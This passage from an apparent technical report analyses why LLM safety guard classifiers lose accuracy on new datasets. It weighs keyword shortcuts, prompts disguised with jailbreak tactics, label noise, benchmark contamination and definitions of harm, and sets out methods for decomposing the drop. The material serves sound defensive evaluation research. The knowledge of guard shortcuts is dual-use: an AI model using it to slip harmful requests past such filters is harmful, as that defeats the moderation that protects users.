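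A comparison within LLaDA-Guard avoids that problem. Lek and colleagues also used the same trained model to predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly, as other guards do. The generative method, which scores the text, had a higher F1 on all five datasets they tested, by 4.1 points on average. The gains were 7.7 and 8.8 points on the two sets of responses but only 0.2 to 1.9 on the three sets of prompts. The comparison probably favours the generative method, because they describe training the model to restore the text, not to predict the verdict.

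LLaDA-Guard needs more compute than most guards because it scores each text six times, while they need only one pass. Whether it also has lower ID accuracy is unknown, because Lek and colleagues compare it with other guards only on held-out benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard were both trained on WildGuard's training data, so running them on WildGuardTest would show how their ID accuracy compares.

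## Checking that keywords caused the drop

When a safeguard model does worse on a new dataset, the keywords have usually shifted, but so have other things. Before attributing the drop to keywords, a tester needs to know how the other causes would show up in the results and how much of the drop they could explain.

### Other reasons for a drop

The new dataset may define harm differently from the guard's policy. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAIv2, one of the prompt-injection detectors that Li and Liu tested, had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of 0 on JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorization, but the change of task explains the drop at least as well. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests, such as one for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Li and Liu counted similar requests from XSTest as benign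 when they trained their own detector. Errors of this kind occur mostly on prompts that the two definitions label differently, and a person applying the guard's policy would make them too.

Disguised requests are another cause. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) created such prompts for its training and test data by collecting jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations and rewriting plain requests with two to seven tactics at a time. Other open guards did reasonably well on the plain requests and much worse on the disguised ones. A tester can check for this by comparing recall on the plain and disguised versions of the same requests.

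Disguises also tend to make prompts longer, and length alone may affect how a guard classifies them. The random-word controls in Tasawong and colleagues' experiments help test this, because random words lengthen a prompt about as much as keywords do. If both kinds of words cause the same number of errors, length is enough to explain the errors.

Accuracy also varies by topic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on JailbreakBench and other datasets. The guards' combined error rate was 8.9% in JailbreakBench's easiest category and 27.8% in its hardest. If accuracy within each topic stays the same, a change in the mix of topics can explain the drop.

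A change of language can look like a keyword shift, because a list of English keywords would match almost nothing in an Indonesian prompt. Testing the guard on a translation of the old test set would show how much accuracy it loses from language alone.

Some apparent errors come from wrong or disputed labels. Three people labeled each prompt in WildGuardTest, and their agreement on whether prompts were harmful was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rao and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, then checked the labels that differed from GPT-4's. Label noise is likely when several guards give the same answer and it differs from the label. But guards that rely on the same shortcut would also give the same answer, so someone still has to reread the texts.

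Finally, a guard may do well on an old benchmark because its training data contained the benchmark or something like it. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless training prompts modeled on XSTest's ten categories. XSTest is therefore not entirely new to WildGuard, even if the training data contained none of XSTest's sentences.

The test setup can also change the score for reasons unrelated to the words in users' prompts. When Young gave ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard, the same prompts in seven instruction templates, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Two other guards sometimes answered the request instead of giving a verdict.

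### Ten guards on public and new prompts

Young mainly compared how guards did on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and on 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful aim in a professional setting. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. All the guards did worse on the new prompts. Young suggests that some may have been trained on the public ones, but acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove it.

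Part of the gap comes from the mix of labels. About 500 of the public prompts were benign, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that passes nearly everything therefore does much better on the public set. The last two columns below show how many harmful prompts each guard flagged, estimated from its reported accuracy for each label.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful flagged, public | Harmful flagged, new |
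|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

The estimates assume that each guard did as well on the ten new benign prompts as on benign prompts overall. If that is wrong, the figures in the last column could be off by up to 7 percentage points.

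LlamaGuard-3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but it flagged nearly the same share of harmful prompts in the public and new sets. Most of its drop therefore comes from the lack of benign prompts in the new set. Qwen3Guard did detect a smaller share of harmful prompts, flagging 91% of those in the public set and about 30% of those in the new one.

Qwen3Guard may have done worse on the new prompts because they were less familiar or because they were harder. If they were just harder for every guard, the ranking should have stayed roughly the same, but Qwen3Guard flagged far more public attacks than Granite Guardian and fewer new ones. A difference between the guards probably contributed to the drop, but that difference may not be familiarity with the public prompts. The new prompts also avoid openly harmful words, so a guard that relies on such words would do worse on them even if it had never seen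 the public prompts.

Differing definitions of harm may also have contributed to the drop. One of the paper's examples of a new prompt is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many operators would want a guard to allow. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but that doesn't show that the guards' developers would have agreed with them.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalize. The size of the gap is a poor measure of this because it, like any drop, can be small even when a guard is inaccurate.

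To measure the effect of familiarity alone, a tester needs new prompts that match the old ones in style and difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes how Scale AI did this for school mathematics with GSM1K, a set of new problems modeled on GSM8K. Some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while some Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new one. The gaps were associated with signs in the models' word probabilities that they had seen the old problems. The survey warns that even this evidence doesn't rule out every other explanation.

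An older guard model could serve as a check. If a guard trained before JailbreakBench came out does equally well on JailbreakBench and on a matched new set, the two sets are about equally hard, at least for that guard. If a newer guard does worse on the new set than on JailbreakBench, familiarity with JailbreakBench becomes a more likely explanation.

### Testing the keyword explanation on its own data

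Tasawong and colleagues attribute WildGuard's results on their six test sets largely to keywords. They argue that WildGuard catches harmful prompts well when harm-associated words are about as common as in its training data, and wrongly flags safe prompts when safe-associated words are rarer than in that data.

XSTest is a problem for the first claim. In its harmful prompts, 36.2% of words are safe-associated and 13.5% are harm-associated, which reverses the pattern in WildGuard's training data, where the figures are 9.6% and 34.4%. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of these prompts, so it must respond to something else, which could be their meaning or alarming words missing from the lists.

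Of the six sets, WildGuard's recall was lowest on WildGuardTest, at 85.1%, even though harm-associated words make up 34.7% of that set's harmful prompts, almost exactly the same share as in training. Tasawong and colleagues point to the set's disguised prompts as an explanation. Their results for other guards support this, because all six guards had their lowest or second-lowest recall on WildGuardTest. A difficulty that affects guards with different training data is unlikely to come from the keywords that WildGuard learned. But disputed labels could also lower every guard's recall, so it would help to see separate results for plain and disguised prompts.

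Across the six sets, the correlation between the share of harm-associated words in harmful prompts and WildGuard's recall is −0.02. Keywords could still affect recall, because the correlation rises to 0.55 without WildGuardTest, and with only six points it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These results refute the claim that the keyword ratios determine recall, but they don't show how much keywords contribute, because topic, length, disguise and definitions of harm also vary between the sets.

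The keyword explanation fits false positives better, since WildGuard's false positive rates on five of the datasets follow the pattern described earlier. Safe-associated words might be rarest in the hardest datasets, so difficulty could also explain the pattern. Comparing WildGuard with NemoGuard on the same prompts controls for any difficulty that affects both guards equally.

A guard's shortfall is how much rarer its safe-associated words are in a test set's safe prompts than in the guard's safe training prompts. On JailbreakBench, the shortfall is 29.3 points for WildGuard and 3.6 for NemoGuard, a difference of 25.7. The table lists these differences next to the differences in false positive rate.

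| Test set | WildGuard's shortfall minus NemoGuard's | WildGuard's false positive rate minus NemoGuard's |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | −9.4 points | −14 points |
| WildGuardTest | 14.9 | −3 |
| ToxicChat | 20.6 | 8 |
| OpenAIMod | 24.9 | 14 |
| JailbreakBench | 25.7 | 19 |

The two columns rise in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. This is the best support for the keyword explanation in the benchmark results, but it is far from proof. WildGuard's low rate on XSTest may come from the XSTest-like prompts in its training data. The guards also learned different definitions of harm. Finally, the comparison leaves out ORBench, where WildGuard may not fit the pattern.

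The same approach slightly weakens the evidence against keywords affecting recall. XSTest is the only one of the six sets on which WildGuard caught a smaller share of harmful prompts than NemoGuard, and also the one whose harmful prompts fit WildGuard's keywords worst and NemoGuard's best. But the difference in recall is only one percentage point, or two prompts out of 200.

### Splitting a drop into two parts

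A tester who has marked the keywords in both datasets can estimate how much of a drop comes from the new mix of cells. Let p be a cell's share of the old data and q its share of the new data, and let a and b be the guard's accuracy in that cell on the old and new data. Then

drop = Σ (p − q) × a + Σ q × (a − b)

where each sum runs over the four cells. The first sum is the part due to the changed mix. The second is the part due to changed accuracy within cells.

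Take the invented guard that misses 40% of harmful requests without the keyword, and suppose its results on new data are as follows:

| Cell | Share of old data | Share of new data | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with keyword | 45% | 25% | 98% | 92% |
| Harmful, without keyword | 5% | 25% | 60% | 48% |
| Safe, with keyword | 5% | 25% | 90% | 84% |
| Safe, without keyword | 45% | 25% | 99% | 96% |

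As before, the new mix alone would lower the guard's accuracy from 96.2% to 86.8%, a drop of 9.4 points. The observed accuracy is 80.0%, so the other 6.8 points come from elsewhere. Reporting the whole 16.2-point drop as the effect of the keyword shift would overstate that effect by almost three quarters.

The split depends partly on whether the effect of the change of mix is calculated with the old or the new accuracies, so a careful tester would report both versions. The formula uses the old ones. With the new ones, the mix accounts for 11.2 points and changes within cells for 5.0. The mix accounts for more of the drop this way because the conflicting cells, which became more common, lost more accuracy than the others.

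The prediction of 86.8% is also uncertain because it relies on cells that contain few texts in the old data. If the old test set has 1,000 texts, each conflicting cell has only 50, and the standard error of the prediction is about 2 points.

The first part also doesn't measure the causal effect of keywords, because harmful requests without a typical keyword may be vaguer, and a guard might miss them for that reason. The second part can include keyword errors too, if the new texts contain misleading words that the tester didn't list.

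Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, ran into a similar problem with images. They grouped images by how uncertain a set of trained networks was about them, then used the networks' accuracy in each group to predict accuracy on new datasets with a different mix of groups. The prediction worked best on CIFAR-10.1 and worst on CINIC-10, which has many wrong labels. They say the method misses errors from wrong labels and from shortcuts that strongly suggest one wrong class, such as a sea background that makes a plane look like a ship. Shortcuts can therefore still cause some of the drop in accuracy that such a split leaves unexplained.

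### Comparing only what the datasets share

The split into cells is a simple case of a more general method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard version, which separates the effect of a change in the inputs from the effect of a change in how inputs relate to labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a tester can only measure the second effect on inputs that occur in both datasets. They therefore construct a shared mix that gives the most weight to inputs common in both:

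s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are how common input x is in the old and new data. Nobody has to estimate them directly. With equal amounts of old and new data, the procedure is:

1. Train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.
2. Weight each old input by the probability that it is new, and each new input by the probability that it is old. Inputs that clearly belong to one dataset then count for little.
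3. Measure the model's accuracy on the old data, the weighted old data, the weighted new data and the new data.

The differences between successive results give three terms: the loss from moving from the old mix to the shared one, the loss on comparable inputs, and the loss from moving to the new mix.

Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether people have a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. About 6.3 points of the drop came from the second term, meaning people who looked alike in the data had different chances of being employed in the two states. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. When they added it and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

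In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and ran it on the general population. Almost the whole loss, 17.2 points, fell in the third term, because the training data had no older people. Adding data on older people improved the model. The terms can therefore point to different remedies.

A guard gives the same text the same verdict, apart from any randomness in its output, so its accuracy on that text can change only if the label does. If the inputs are whole texts, a large second term would therefore suggest a new definition of harm or noisy labels.

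In practice, two text datasets rarely overlap enough for this method to work. Fomin's simple classifier, for example, nearly always identified which dataset a prompt came from. With a classifier that accurate, most texts would get a weight close to zero and the result would depend on a few unusual ones. Cai and colleagues warn that the method isn't valid if the datasets have no inputs in common. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which proposes a related method, suggests first reducing text to a few numerical features or understandable concepts.

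The four cells are one such reduction, and Cai and colleagues' method allows it. The datasets then overlap as long as every cell contains texts from both. For the invented guard, the method attributes about 10.7 points to the mix and 5.4 to lower accuracy within cells, a split that lies between the two earlier answers. With cells, however, the second term no longer isolates a change in labels, because texts in the same cell may still differ in topic, length or disguise.

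The method also requires a score that is an average over individual texts, so it works for accuracy, and for recall if the tester uses only harmful texts, but not directly for F1 or the worst-cell score.

### Domain shift or dependence on a shortcut

Splitting a drop shows where the guard lost accuracy but not whether it depends on a keyword. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, draw this distinction for detectors of fake speech. In a domain shift, conditions unrelated to the label change, for example when recordings pass through a phone line. This makes almost any detector worse, even one that learned the right features. Dependence on a shortcut requires two conditions, which for a guard would be:

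1. The keyword goes with the label in the training data, although it doesn't make a text harmful.
2. The guard's internal representation of a text still varies with the keyword when the features that do make a text harmful stay the same.

A tester can check the first condition by counting words, but has to change the model's input to check the second. In the speech data, real and fake recordings had different amounts of silence, so Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence to the start of the fake ones. The penalty score for errors rose to about 65 times its original value for a detector whose training hadn't addressed this difference. It rose by only 49% for another detector, whose training had included trimming the silence.

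The difference is smaller in absolute terms. The first detector's cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26 and the second's from 0.20 to about 0.30. The second still had the higher cost, but silence clearly affected the first more. Phone compression, by contrast, raised the two costs by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. Rubio and colleagues treat an even loss across models as a sign of domain shift and a loss limited to certain models as a sign of a shortcut.

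The same comparison could help with guards, but it isn't conclusive. Guards that share training data can share a shortcut and fail together, which would look like a domain shift. A drop limited to one guard could also come from how that guard defines harm. Replacing "kill" may change what a prompt asks for, whereas adding silence leaves the speech intact, so style words are safer to test.

WildGuard's training data tied questions to safety, while NemoGuard's apparently tied them to harm. Rewriting safe commands as questions would test whether both guards depend on these associations. If they do, WildGuard's false positive rate should fall and NemoGuard's should rise. Harder topics, longer prompts or noisy labels are very unlikely to explain that result, because the requests and their labels would stay the same.
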